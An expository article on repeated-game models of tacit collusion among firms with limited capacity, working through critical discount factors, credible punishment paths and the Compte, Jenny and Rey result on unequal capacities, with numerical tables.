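# Unequal capacity and the power to punish in repeated-game models of collusion

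## What holds collusion together, and where does capacity come in?

In economics, collusion means that firms that could compete keep their prices above the competitive level and share the extra profit. Economists study it mostly with repeated games, mathematical models in which the same players face the same choice each period and can base their actions on what the others did before. The firms face much the same problem in all of these models. When the others charge a high price, each firm does best in the short run by charging slightly less and taking their customers. Competition law in most countries forbids price-fixing, so courts won't enforce an agreement to keep prices high, and the prospect of a price war has to deter undercutting instead.

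A firm's capacity, the most it can supply in one period, affects collusion in two ways. A firm with little spare capacity gains little by undercutting, because it cannot serve the customers it would win. But rivals with little spare capacity cannot do much harm to a firm that cheats. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003) start from these two effects in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, and note that most earlier work covered only firms of equal capacity or markets with two firms. The equal-capacity case is still the place to begin, because it includes every part of the model and the arithmetic is short.

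Collusion may be explicit, resting on communication and agreement, or tacit, resting on mutual expectation alone. Tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explain that economists use the word because the resulting prices may look like those of a cartel. Escrihuela-Villar (2026), in *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution*, makes the same distinction, defining collusion as any outcome with prices high relative to those of a single round of competition, and a cartel as the case where firms coordinate openly. Both depend on the same threat of punishment, since cartel members can also cheat on their partners. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that communication raised profits in laboratory markets with any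 number of firms. The models below mostly leave communication out. They determine which arrangements would hold once firms had reached them, but explain little about how firms reach them.

### Repetition and patience

Suppose first that two firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and either firm could serve the whole market alone, so capacity does not matter. If they compete only once, each has reason to undercut the other at any price above zero, and the price falls to zero. If they compete repeatedly, they can do better by both charging a high price as long as neither has ever undercut it, and returning to ordinary competition permanently if either does. Escrihuela-Villar traces this approach to James Friedman's 1971 work.

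According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation must meet two conditions. It must cost a cheating firm enough to deter cheating, and the firms must want to carry it out when the time comes. A return to ordinary competition meets the second condition because each firm is doing the best it can against the others in the one-shot equilibrium (the outcome of a single period of competition with no regard to the future).

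Whether a firm keeps to a collusive agreement depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate r per period, δ = 1/(1 + r). A chance that the market will disappear before the next period also lowers δ. Suppose two firms collude on a high price and split a profit of 100 equally each period. Each firm's stream of 50 per period is worth 50/(1 − δ) today. A firm that undercuts earns 100 once and nothing afterwards. Collusion therefore holds if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which requires δ to be at least 1/2. This minimum is the critical discount factor, δ*. A higher δ* makes collusion harder because firms must be more patient to sustain it.

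A critical discount factor of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per period, and a period here is only the time that rivals need to answer a price cut. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if firms can change their prices only once every T periods, the threshold rises to (1/2)^(1/T), or about 0.94 when a period is a month and firms set prices once a year. Even that implies a very high interest rate. The critical discount factor is therefore more useful for ranking markets by how easily collusion holds in them than for predicting whether a given pair of firms will collude.

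### The market in a single period

Capacity enters the model as a fixed limit on how much each firm can produce, and production up to that limit costs nothing. Each of M buyers wants one unit and will pay at most 1 for it. The firms set their prices simultaneously. Buyers go first to the cheapest firm, those it cannot serve go to the next cheapest, and so on. Economists call this Bertrand–Edgeworth competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described price competition between firms that could each supply every buyer, and Francis Edgeworth, who added the limit on supply.

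If the firms' total capacity K is no larger than M, each firm charges 1 and sells all it can make, so none gains by undercutting the others. Collusion therefore matters only when K is larger than M.

If M = 100 and two firms can each supply 60, they sell 50 each at equal prices, and either can sell 60 by cutting its price slightly. They therefore undercut each other until the price reaches two thirds. A firm that charges 1 still sells to the 40 buyers its rival cannot supply and earns 40, which is more than it would earn from selling 60 units below two thirds. Once the price is that low, a firm would rather go back to 1, its rival would then raise its own price to just under 1, and the undercutting would start again. No pair of fixed prices is stable. In equilibrium, both firms choose their prices at random between two thirds and 1, so neither can tell in advance which will be cheaper.

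Fonseca and Normann (2013), in *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, give the price distribution for any number of equal firms. In this example, the probability that a firm charges p or less is 3 − 2/p, which rises from 0 at a price of two thirds to 1 at a price of 1. A firm that charges p sells 60 units if its rival charges more and 40 if its rival charges less, so on average it earns p × (60 − 20 × (3 − 2/p)). This equals 40 at every price in that range, so the firms are willing to randomise.

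The 40 is more than the outcome of one round of competition. It is also the firm's guaranteed profit, the amount that it can earn however hard the others punish it (the technical terms are minmax profit and security level). Even a rival that gave its goods away could supply only 60 buyers, and the other 40 would have to pay 1 or go without. In general,

guaranteed profit of a firm = max(0, M − the combined capacity of the others).

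When the others can serve the whole market between them, the guaranteed profit is zero.

Because the firms here are equal, ordinary competition already reduces each one to its guaranteed profit. No punishment can push a firm below that level, even if its rivals respond to cheating by setting prices far below the usual ones for a time. As Fonseca and Normann point out, this means that no punishment is harsher than a return to ordinary competition. Lambson (1987), in *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found that credible punishments can drive firms down to this minimum under much weaker assumptions about how buyers are divided among sellers.

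### The deviation test

Write C for the profit that a firm earns per period while everyone colludes, D for what it earns in the one period in which it deviates (undercuts the agreed price and sells up to capacity), and P for its profit per period under punishment. Colluding for ever is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

Deviating now, with punishment from the next period on, is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). The firm keeps to the arrangement if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns the condition into C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, and solving for δ gives

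δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

Fonseca and Normann (2008), in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, use the test in this form, and it recurs throughout the literature. A rearrangement makes it easier to see what is being weighed:

D − C ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (C − P).

The left side is the temptation, a one-time gain. The right side is the loss from punishment in each later period, multiplied by the present value of one unit of profit in every period from the next one on. That multiplier is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 9 when δ is 0.9. Every firm in the arrangement has to pass the test, so the arrangement's δ* is the highest of its members' thresholds.

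In the market with M = 100 and a capacity of 60 for each firm, the firms collude by charging 1 and selling 50 each. The table compares this market with one where each firm can supply 80.

| | Capacities 60 and 60 | Capacities 80 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from colluding (C) | 50 | 50 |
| Profit from deviating (D) | 60 | 80 |
| Profit under punishment (P) | 40 | 20 |
| One-off gain (D − C) | 10 | 30 |
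| Loss in each later period (C − P) | 10 | 30 |
| Critical discount factor δ* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The extra capacity triples both the temptation and the punishment. With two firms of capacity k, the gain from deviating is k − M/2, and the loss under punishment is M/2 − (M − k), which is also k − M/2. Each unit of capacity that a firm has beyond its collusive sales lets it take one unit from its rival, whether to cheat or to punish it. Since the firms are equal, the gain and the loss change together and δ* stays at one half, even when each firm can serve the whole market, where D is 100 and P is zero.

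This result depends on both the collusive price and the division of sales. If the firms with 60 units each collude at a price of 0.9 rather than 1, each earns 45 by colluding and 54 by deviating, but its guaranteed profit is still 40, because a firm under punishment can charge 1 whatever the old agreement was. The threshold rises to 9/14, or about 0.64. A lower collusive price is thus harder to sustain in this model than the highest one, so the analysis can consider only a price of 1. If the firms charge 1 but split the market 55 to 45, the firm with 45 gains 15 by deviating and loses only 5 a period afterwards, so its threshold rises to 0.75. The other firm's threshold falls to 0.25, but this does not make collusion easier to sustain, because collusion ends as soon as either firm deviates.

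### More than two equal firms

Capacity also cancels out of the critical discount factor when there are more than two firms. Suppose n equal firms have capacity k each, and any n − 1 of them are too small to serve the whole market of size M. A firm gains k − M/n by deviating. Under punishment it loses (n − 1) times that amount per period, because each of its n − 1 rivals uses its spare capacity in the price war. The critical discount factor is therefore 1/n, a value that both Compte and colleagues and Fonseca and Normann obtain. Within that range, it depends on neither capacity nor market size. Three firms with 40 units each can therefore collude more easily (δ* = 1/3) than two firms with 60 each (δ* = 1/2), although total capacity is the same. Without capacity limits, a third firm makes collusion harder, because the threshold is 1 − 1/n and rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

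However, the punishment stops growing once any n − 1 firms can serve all the buyers. The guaranteed profit is then zero, and more capacity only adds to the temptation to deviate. For three firms in a market of 100, this happens at 50 units each. δ* is 1/3 up to that point, 0.58 at 80 units each, and 2/3 at 100 or more. With two equal firms, there is no range where capacity adds only to the temptation, because once one firm can serve the whole market, extra capacity can't increase what it sells by deviating.

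Brock and Scheinkman (1985), in *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, had already found the same two forces when firms enter a market with their own capacity. A new member reduces everyone's share of the collusive profit but increases what each would lose if the cartel failed, so the best price the cartel can enforce can either rise or fall as the number of firms grows. The simpler market used here behaves similarly. With M = 100 and 60 units per firm, δ* falls from 0.50 for two firms to 0.44 for three, then rises to 0.58 for four.

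The exact cancellation depends on the special assumption that buyers want the same quantity at every price up to 1 and nothing above it. Compte and colleagues note that where demand falls gradually as the price rises, the effect of capacity on punishment can outweigh its effect on temptation, and extra capacity may then make collusion easier. Capacity still affects both temptation and punishment in other markets, but the two effects need not cancel exactly.

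The other special assumption is that the firms are equal. If 20 units of capacity move from one firm to the other in the first example, the firms have 80 and 40 instead of 60 each. The larger firm is now guaranteed sales of 60 units at a price of 1 whatever its rival does, while the smaller firm is guaranteed only 20. They cannot split the market equally, because the smaller firm has only 40 units to sell. If it sells all 40, the larger firm earns 60 both by colluding and under punishment, so it has no reason to refrain from undercutting. The larger firm therefore needs a larger share, but every unit it gains makes the smaller firm readier to cheat. The equal case cannot show whether any division of sales would keep both firms from cheating, or how patient they would have to be, which is the question Compte and colleagues studied.

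## How hard can firms with limited capacity punish one another?

A price war also lowers the profits of the firms that start it, so not every threat of one is believable. Suppose again that M = 100 and two firms each have a capacity of 60, and that one threatens to give its goods away for ever if the other undercuts it. Carrying out the threat would hold the cheat to its guaranteed profit of 40 a period. But the firm that made the threat would earn nothing, when it could sell 60 units at just under the price of 1 that its rival would then be charging, so the rival has no reason to believe it. Game theorists count a punishment as credible only if every firm, at every stage, does at least as well by going along with it as by doing anything else. They call a set of strategies with this property a subgame perfect equilibrium.

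A permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium passes this test, but the firms cannot choose how severe that punishment is. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2009), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint*, regard this as the weakness of all models that rely on such a punishment. If ordinary competition is still fairly profitable, a firm that cheats keeps earning that profit forever.

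Firms can sometimes credibly punish one another more harshly than this. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, studied equal firms that choose quantities rather than prices. He found that the best punishments that treat all firms alike take a stick-and-carrot form, with a short spell of very low profits followed by a return to collusion. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, extended the idea to repeated games in general. A plan for n players needs only n + 1 paths, one to follow at the start and one punishment path for each player. If a player deviates, its punishment path begins, and if it deviates again, the path restarts. The punishment does not have to depend on the size of the deviation. Abreu proved that plans of this kind can sustain any outcome that more complicated credible strategies can.

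### A punishment path worked through

Compte and colleagues construct punishments in which all firms respond to a deviation by charging 0 for some number of periods (possibly none), an intermediate price for one period, and 1 from then on. With capacities of 60 and 60 and δ = 0.5, the firms can skip the periods at 0. Both charge 0.6 for one period, sell 50 units each and earn 30, and then go back to earning 50. The average profit per period, with a weight of 1 − δ on the first period and δ on everything after it, is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40, which equals the guaranteed profit.

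The table lists a firm's options in the punishment period when its rival charges 0.6 and any deviation restarts the punishment.

| Choice in the punishment period | Profit now | Average afterwards | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 0.6 as planned | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Undercut slightly and sell 60 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Charge 1 and sell to the 40 buyers left over | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Neither alternative is more profitable than complying. The firm that was cheated faces the same choice as the cheat and has to accept 30 for a period, although it did nothing wrong, because refusing would restart the price war. The first and last rows tie, so the firms cannot punish each other any harder. At any punishment price below 0.6, the path would be worth less than 40, and both firms would rather charge 1. The path is also just enough to deter cheating in the first place, because undercutting the collusive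 price brings 60 once and an average of 40 afterwards, which comes to 50, the same as colluding.

More patient firms need a longer punishment, because one bad period hardly lowers their average profit. At δ = 0.9 they have to charge 0 for two periods and about 0.88 for a third before returning to 1. Selling at 0 can be enforced, even though a firm could charge 1 and earn 40 at once, as long as the average value of the punishment path, V, is at least the guaranteed profit, G. A firm that deviates while the price is 0 gets at most G now and V afterwards, an average of (1 − δ)G + δV, which is no more than V when V ≥ G. Later periods are easier to enforce because the return to collusion is closer.

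In this market, the short price war leaves firms with the same overall payoff as a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium, and only the timing differs. Compte and colleagues note that the two punishments are equally harsh in every two-firm market in their model. With three firms of unequal size, their punishment path can be strictly harsher than the permanent return.

Capacity limits are one reason a punishment may have to last more than one period. In Abreu's model, firms can produce any amount at a loss, so a single period can be as painful as necessary. A firm with limited capacity can lose only so much in one period, and here, where production costs nothing, it can't earn less than zero. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues found that when losses per period are limited, firms can compensate with a longer punishment, but usually only in part, because they discount the later losses.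 The exception is where the punishment is already as harsh as firms will accept without abandoning the arrangement. They also cite work by Gagné and colleagues, who found that after Quebec's government set a minimum price for petrol, price wars became milder but lasted longer, and average margins hardly changed.

### Why the number of equal firms matters

Brock and Scheinkman used the simpler threat of a permanent return to competition. They assumed identical firms that split sales equally when they charge the same price. Their buyers differ in how much they will pay, so demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

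Suppose that buyers want 100 × (1 − p) units at a price of p, and that each firm can produce 20 units at no cost. A monopolist would charge 0.5, sell 50 units and earn 25. The table applies Brock and Scheinkman's model to this market. Its third column gives the discount factor, δ, that firms need to sustain the monopoly price, and the last two columns show the best they can do if δ is only 0.6.

| Firms | One-shot profit per firm | δ* for a price of 0.5 | Highest price at δ = 0.6 | Profit per firm at that price |
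|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 6.24 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 4.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 3.52 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 2.88 |

Three firms have a combined capacity of 60 units, only slightly more than a monopolist would sell. Competition lowers the price to 0.4 but cuts each firm's profit only from 8.33 to 8, a weak punishment for undercutting the monopoly price, which earns a firm 10. At δ = 0.6, these firms cannot improve on competition. A fourth and a fifth firm add capacity that makes a price war much worse, so the sustainable price rises. With six or more firms, one-shot profits are zero, so extra firms cannot make the punishment harsher and only make collusion harder.

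As firms enter, the highest sustainable price and the industry's total profit therefore rise and then fall. In this example, profit per firm falls throughout because more firms share the total. But the part of each firm's profit that comes from collusion rises from zero with three firms to 4.17 with six, then falls.

Brock and Scheinkman also concluded that doubling both the number of buyers and the number of firms does not make collusion easier or harder, because each firm's temptation to cheat and its loss from being punished stay the same. This runs against the usual view of large markets.

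### Punishing firms of different sizes

Lambson's 1987 paper shows that when firms are equal, credible threats can push a firm's profit down to the level it can guarantee itself, so no harsher punishment is possible. Unequal firms are harder to analyse. Abreu wrote in 1986 that the best asymmetric punishments "have a rather complicated structure" (quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)*, 2010), and he could not describe them as fully as the symmetric ones.

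In the market with capacities of 80 and 40, one-shot competition holds the larger firm to its guaranteed profit of 60, but it is too mild to hold the smaller firm to its guaranteed 20. The larger firm needs a price of at least 0.75 to earn 60 from selling all its 80 units, so it never charges less. The smaller firm can therefore sell all its 40 units at just under 0.75 and earn 30.

The harshest credible punishments follow a similar pattern. According to the abstract of Lambson's *Some Results on Optimal Penal Codes in Asymmetric Bertrand Supergames* (1994), these punishments hold the largest firm to exactly its guaranteed profit. Compte and colleagues, summarizing the same paper, write that smaller firms keep more than their guaranteed profit unless all the firms are very patient. Pushing a small firm's profit lower would require the large firm to cut its price further, which it may be unwilling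 to do.

Lambson's abstract also covers collusion that is barely sustainable, where the firms are only just patient enough. If no firm can serve the whole market alone, the largest firm then uses more of its capacity than the others do. The deviation test suggests why. At a collusive price of 1, a firm that undercuts sells its whole capacity k, so dividing the test by k gives

C/k ≥ (1 − δ) + δ × P/k.

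The left side is the fraction of its capacity that the firm uses under collusion. P/k cannot fall below 60/80, or three quarters, for the firm with 80 units, but it could fall as low as one half for the firm with 40. If the punishments push the smaller firm's P/k below three quarters, the larger firm must be allowed to run closer to full capacity to keep it from cheating.

Lambson found that in a market with one large firm and a fringe of small competitors, the large firm may leave much of its capacity idle, while the high price it maintains lets the small firms sell nearly all they can make.

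It is less clear how much inequality it takes to weaken collusion. In *Optimal Penal Codes in Nearly Symmetrical Bertrand Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, Lambson (1995) found that when firms differ slightly in capacity, cost or patience, the harshest punishments "almost always" give every firm only its guaranteed profit. Compte and colleagues cite this paper as showing that even a slight asymmetry in capacity hurts collusion, but in the abstract Lambson makes only the claim about punishments. Both claims can be true, because whether collusion holds also depends on what a firm gains by cheating.

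In the simple market with M = 100, though, a slight inequality need not make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose the firms have capacities of 62 and 58, so their guaranteed profits are 42 and 38, and δ is 0.5. They collude by selling 52 and 48 units at a price of 1. After any deviation they charge 0.6 for one period and sell about 53.3 and 46.7 units, which earns them 32 and 28. They then return to collusion, so the punishment is worth an average of 42 and 38 per period, which equals their guaranteed profits. Neither firm gains by deviating at any stage, so the critical discount factor is still one half. The arrangement depends on shifting some sales to the larger firm during the price war. With capacities of 80 and 40 the same construction fails, because the larger firm would have to sell 83 units.

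### Which buyers go to which firm

Which buyers the cheaper firm serves affects the outcome only if buyers differ in how much they will pay. A model then needs a rationing rule, an assumption about who gets the cheap units when there are too few. Brock and Scheinkman used efficient rationing, in which the buyers willing to pay most buy first, leaving the more expensive firm with the customers who value the good least. *Collusion with capacity constraints under a sales maximization rationing rule* (Notsu, 2018) compares this with the opposite rule, which might fit a luxury good whose richest buyers will not spend time queuing or hunting for a bargain.

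With the same straight-line demand and two firms of 60 units each, Notsu's formulas give a firm a guaranteed profit of 4 under efficient rationing and about 14 if the least willing buyers go first. Under this second rule, the harshest price the rival can set also changes, to about 0.23, where it serves buyers who would otherwise have paid the other firm a good price. If the rival gave its goods away, it would use up its capacity on the 60 buyers who value them least, and the other firm could charge the remaining 40 buyers 0.6 and earn 24.

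A higher guaranteed profit weakens the punishment, and Notsu found that collusion between firms with very large capacities does require more patience under the second rule. For a range of smaller capacities, it requires less, because the firms can earn more by charging different prices. One sells at a low price to buyers with little to spend, the other charges the remaining buyers a high price, and the firms take turns charging the low price. With 60 units each, prices of 0.2 and 0.8 earn them 28 in total, compared with 25 if both charge the monopoly price.

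The rule thus changes how low a firm can be pushed, but Lambson's 1987 result holds under all the rules in common use.

How buyers split between firms that charge the same price also affects how hard the firms can punish each other. In the market with 60 units each and M = 100, suppose that buyers split 55 to 45 at equal prices. If a series of common prices gives the less favoured firm only its guaranteed 40, the other firm earns 40 × 55/45, or about 49. Under any harsher series, the less favoured firm would charge 1 instead. Dechenaux, in *Essays on collusion with capacity constrained firms*, constructed two-phase punishments that bring both firms in a duopoly down to their guaranteed profits in a wide range of cases. These punishments sustain collusion for some discount factors and some splits of buyers where those in earlier work fail.

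*Endogenous Rationing, Price Dispersion, and Collusion in Capacity Constrained Supergames* (Dechenaux and Kovenock, 2003) models two firms that each set both a price and a maximum quantity. For many pairs of capacities, the smaller firm does best in a stable arrangement if it charges less than its rival and turns some customers away. This makes cheating less attractive to the larger firm, which could take the smaller firm's sales only by going below the lower price on everything it sold. For some capacities and discount factors, Dechenaux and Kovenock found such price differences in all of the best stable arrangements. A firm that sells slightly below its rival may therefore be keeping to a collusive arrangement rather than breaking it.

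## What did Compte, Jenny and Rey prove about unequal capacities?

When firms differ in size, the best way to punish one of them may involve shifting sales from firm to firm during the price war. There are so many ways to do this that the full problem is very hard to solve. Compte and colleagues therefore considered only arrangements in which all firms charge the same price in any one period and each firm keeps a constant market share, in price wars as well as in collusion. A firm that breaks the arrangement can still charge any price. Compte and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction excludes some punishments that firms might want to use, but it gives an exact formula for the critical discount factor, δ*, which they can use to compare distributions of capacity.

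The formula matters most when R, the combined capacity of all firms except the largest, is less than the market size M. The largest firm then has a guaranteed profit of M − R. If R is at least M, a price war can bring every firm's profit down to zero, and inequality has different effects.

### Two conditions for every firm

Let s be the number of units a firm sells when all firms collude at a price of 1. Since production costs nothing, s is also the firm's collusive profit. Let k be its relevant capacity (its capacity or M, whichever is smaller) and G its guaranteed profit. Let v be the fraction of its collusive profit that a firm earns on average over the punishment path, including the return to collusion at the end. Because shares never change, v is the same for every firm, and a lower v means a harsher price war.

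Collusion at these shares requires two things of each firm:

sv ≥ G

s ≥ (1 − δ)k + δsv

The first limits how severe a punishment can be. A firm can charge 1 for ever and collect G, so it will not follow any path worth less than G. The second is the deviation test, with s, k and sv replacing C, D and P.

Collusion fails if either condition fails. Compte and colleagues also proved the converse, that the firms can collude if a single value of v satisfies both conditions for every firm. Their proof uses the punishment path already described, with its length and intermediate price set so that the path is worth exactly v. The first condition keeps firms from abandoning the path while the price is very low, and the second keeps them from undercutting once the price has recovered.

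The same proof shows that if the firms can sustain any collusion at a given set of constant shares, they can sustain a price of 1 at those shares.

The second condition can also be written as

k/s − 1 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − v).

The left side is the firm's gain from undercutting as a fraction of its collusive profit, and 1 − v is the fraction that every firm loses under punishment. The condition must hold for the firm with the largest proportional gain. The loss cannot exceed what the firm with the highest G/s will accept. These may be two different firms, and the division of sales matters because their constraints conflict.

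Compte and colleagues published the article in the *European Economic Review* in 2002, and the text posted online is a version dated November 2003. The posted text contains a slip in the easier case, where R is at least M. Punishment then leaves every firm with nothing, so the second condition reduces to s ≥ (1 − δ)k, or δ ≥ 1 − s/k. The condition is hardest to satisfy for the firm that uses the smallest fraction of its capacity, so the threshold is 1 minus the *minimum* of s/k, but the posted text has the maximum. The formula that follows it is correct, and the slip does not affect the case where R is below M.

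### How should the firms divide the sales?

If two firms have capacities of 80 and 60 in a market of 100, the larger is guaranteed 40 and the smaller 20. Three ways of splitting the market give quite different results.

| Sales of the two firms | Largest proportional gain from undercutting | Largest proportional loss under punishment | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 60% (larger firm) | 20% | 0.75 |
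| 57.1 and 42.9 | 40% (both firms) | 30% | 0.57 |
| 66.7 and 33.3 | 80% (smaller firm) | 40% | 0.67 |

The last row divides sales in proportion to guaranteed profits. This makes the harshest punishment possible, since both firms reach their guaranteed profits at the same point, but the smaller firm sells so little that it could add 80 per cent to its profit by undercutting. The middle row divides sales in proportion to capacity, which keeps the largest proportional gain as small as it can be. The punishment is then milder because the larger firm refuses anything worse than a 30 per cent loss, while the smaller one could be pushed further. Compte and colleagues proved that when R is below M, proportional shares always come out best, and that

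δ* = largest relevant capacity / total relevant capacity.

In this example it is 80/140, or 0.57.

The proof squeezes the largest firm's sales from both sides. From here on, s and k refer to the largest firm, so total relevant capacity is k + R. Its guaranteed profit is M − R, and the punishment cannot take it any lower, so sv in its deviation condition is at least M − R. Putting that in gives

s ≥ (1 − δ)k + δ(M − R), or δ ≥ (k − s)/(k + R − M).

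The more the largest firm sells, the less patient it needs to be.

The smaller firms sell M − s between them. If their deviation conditions all hold, so does the sum of those conditions:

M − s ≥ (1 − δ)R + δ(M − s)v.

The largest firm's refusal to accept less than M − R means that v is at least (M − R)/s. Substituting this, multiplying through by s and collecting terms gives

[s − (M − R)] × (δM − s) ≥ 0.

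The first bracket is positive, because the largest firm must earn more from colluding than its guaranteed profit. The second therefore cannot be negative, so the discount factor δ must be at least s/M, the largest firm's share of the market. If that share is any larger, the smaller firms have too little to lose by deviating.

With capacities of 80, 20 and 20 and M = 100, the two requirements look like this:

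| Sales of the largest firm | δ that the largest firm needs | δ that the small firms need |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 66.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

One column falls as the other rises, so the lowest δ that satisfies every firm is where the two are equal. Setting (k − s)/(k + R − M) equal to s/M gives s = M × k/(k + R), which is the largest firm's proportional share, and both requirements then equal k/(k + R). Every deviation condition must then hold with equality, so each smaller firm must sell the same fraction of its capacity as the largest firm does.

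The smaller firms will also accept the punishment, because a small firm's guaranteed profit is small even relative to its capacity. When no firm can serve the market alone, a firm whose rivals all sell at full capacity can sell only its own capacity minus the industry's entire excess capacity, K − M. An excess of 20 units reduces the sales of a firm with 80 units of capacity by a quarter and leaves a firm with 20 units with no sales. A price war that the largest firm is just willing to accept therefore leaves the other firms with at least their guaranteed profits.

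Compte and colleagues explain in a footnote why limiting the gain from cheating matters more than strengthening the punishment. When shares are proportional to capacity, every firm has the same percentage gain from undercutting. Any shift in sales from those shares raises some firm's gain faster than it can strengthen the punishment. With capacities of 80 and 60, moving one unit of sales to the larger firm raises that firm's loss under punishment from 30 to 31.2 per cent, but it raises the smaller firm's gain from cheating from 40 to 43.3 per cent.

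Only firms that are barely patient enough to collude have to divide the market this way. Compte and colleagues also worked out the range of shares that allow two firms to collude. In the market with capacities of 80 and 60, the smaller firm must sell 42.9 units at the minimum δ of 0.57. It can sell anything from 35 to 46 units at a δ of 0.65, and anything from 24 to 56 at 0.9, so a patient pair can collude even if the smaller firm has the larger share. An equal split is possible only when δ is at least 0.75. If a pair insisted on an equal split, perhaps because it seemed fair or was easy to agree on, they would fail to collude at discount factors from 0.57 up to 0.75, where another division would have worked.

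### One total capacity, three distributions

The effect of inequality is easiest to see when total capacity is fixed. In each market below, M = 100, K = 120, and three firms divide sales in proportion to capacity.

| | 40, 40, 40 | 60, 30, 30 | 80, 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's profit from colluding | 33.3 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Its profit from undercutting | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Its profit under punishment | 20 | 40 | 60 |
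| Gain from undercutting, as a share of collusive profit | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss under punishment, as a share of collusive profit | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| δ* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the last market, the firm with 80 units earns 66.7 a period by colluding. Undercutting brings it 80 once, a gain of 13.3. The harshest punishment then leaves it an average of 60 a period, a loss of 6.7. It therefore needs a δ of at least 13.3/20, or two thirds, to resist undercutting. At exactly that δ, the price war lasts a single period, in which every firm charges 0.7. The two small firms can't punish it more harshly because they have only 40 units between them.

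Unequal capacities weaken the punishment for undercutting, cutting the loss from 40 per cent of collusive profit to 10, but they don't change the proportional gain from undercutting. Under proportional shares, undercutting raises every firm's profit by the same fraction, K/M − 1, as long as no firm can serve the market alone. In the table, that fraction is 20 per cent in all three markets. This result is usually summarised as showing that large members of a cartel are the most tempted to cheat. Ivaldi and colleagues write that the larger firm "gains more in the short-term" and has less to fear afterwards. The first half is true in units of profit, since the firm with 80 units of capacity gains 13.3 by undercutting and a firm with 20 gains only 3.3, but the larger firm also has four times as much collusive profit at stake.

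Punishment hurts the large firm as much as the others, in proportion to its size. A firm with 20 units earns 16.7 by colluding, 20 by undercutting and 15 under punishment, so its threshold is also two thirds. Its rivals have 100 units between them and could serve every buyer, so it is guaranteed no profit. The price war still leaves it with 15 because, with constant shares, its profit can't fall further without the large firm's falling below the 60 it is guaranteed. The large firm's guarantee therefore limits how severely any firm can be punished, which makes the small firms as hard to discipline as the large one.

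The summary does hold for a large firm that gets less than its proportional share. Suppose firms with capacities of 80 and 60 split the market equally. The larger firm gains 30 by undercutting and loses only 10 a period under punishment, so it needs a δ of at least 0.75 to keep colluding. The smaller firm gains 10 and needs a δ of only 0.5, even if the price war leaves it with as much as 40. Ivaldi and colleagues make their remark before they adjust the shares, and conclude from it that the larger firm must have more of the market. Once they divide sales in proportion to capacity, the two firms' conditions are the same in their derivation too.

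As long as R stays below M, how the smaller firms divide R among themselves has no effect on δ*, so capacities of 60, 50 and 10 give the same 1/2 as 60, 30 and 30. Under the same condition, moving capacity between firms changes δ* only if the largest firm gives it up or receives it. A merger between two of the firms with 40 units each would leave one firm with 80 and another with 40. This would raise δ* from 1/3 to 2/3, even though there would be one fewer firm to deter from cheating.

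A fall in demand does not change δ* unless it leaves the largest firm with more capacity than there are buyers. If M drops from 100 to 90 in the market with capacities of 80, 20 and 20, δ* stays at 2/3. If M drops to 70, the largest firm's relevant capacity is also 70, and δ* falls to 70/110, or 0.64. Collusion becomes slightly easier because the large firm has fewer customers to win by undercutting, while the small firms can still take as many customers from it as before.

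Compte and colleagues also showed that, for a given total capacity K no larger than M × n/(n − 1), collusion is easiest when all n firms have equal capacities. The largest of the n firms must have at least K/n, so δ* cannot fall below 1/n, and it reaches that minimum only when capacities are equal. For three firms and M = 100, this result applies to every total capacity up to 150.

### A shorter derivation

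Fonseca and Normann reach the same threshold with much less work by letting the firms return to one-shot competition for good after any deviation. They assume that buyers divide in proportion to capacity when prices are equal, and that even the smallest firm would still sell something at the highest price in the market. Under those assumptions all three profits in the deviation test are proportional to the firm's own capacity. If k_i is the capacity of firm i and k_n that of the largest firm, then:

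- colluding at a price of 1 brings k_i × M/K;
- undercutting brings k_i;
- one-shot competition brings k_i × (M − R)/k_n.

The last of these follows the same reasoning as the earlier example with capacities of 80 and 40. The largest firm never charges less than (M − R)/k_n, and each smaller firm can sell all its capacity just below that price.

In the test δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), k_i appears in every term and cancels, leaving

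δ ≥ (1 − M/K) / (1 − (M − R)/k_n).

Since M − R equals k_n − (K − M), the numerator is (K − M)/K and the denominator is (K − M)/k_n. Their ratio, k_n/K, is the threshold for every firm, large or small.

A harsher punishment would not help firms that divide sales in this way. Fonseca and Normann point out that a harsher price war could lower the other firms' thresholds but not the largest firm's, because one-shot competition already holds the largest firm to its guaranteed profit. Garrod and Olczak (2014), in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints*, likewise point out that when demand varies unpredictably, no punishment can bring the threshold below k_n/K as long as buyers divide in proportion to capacity.

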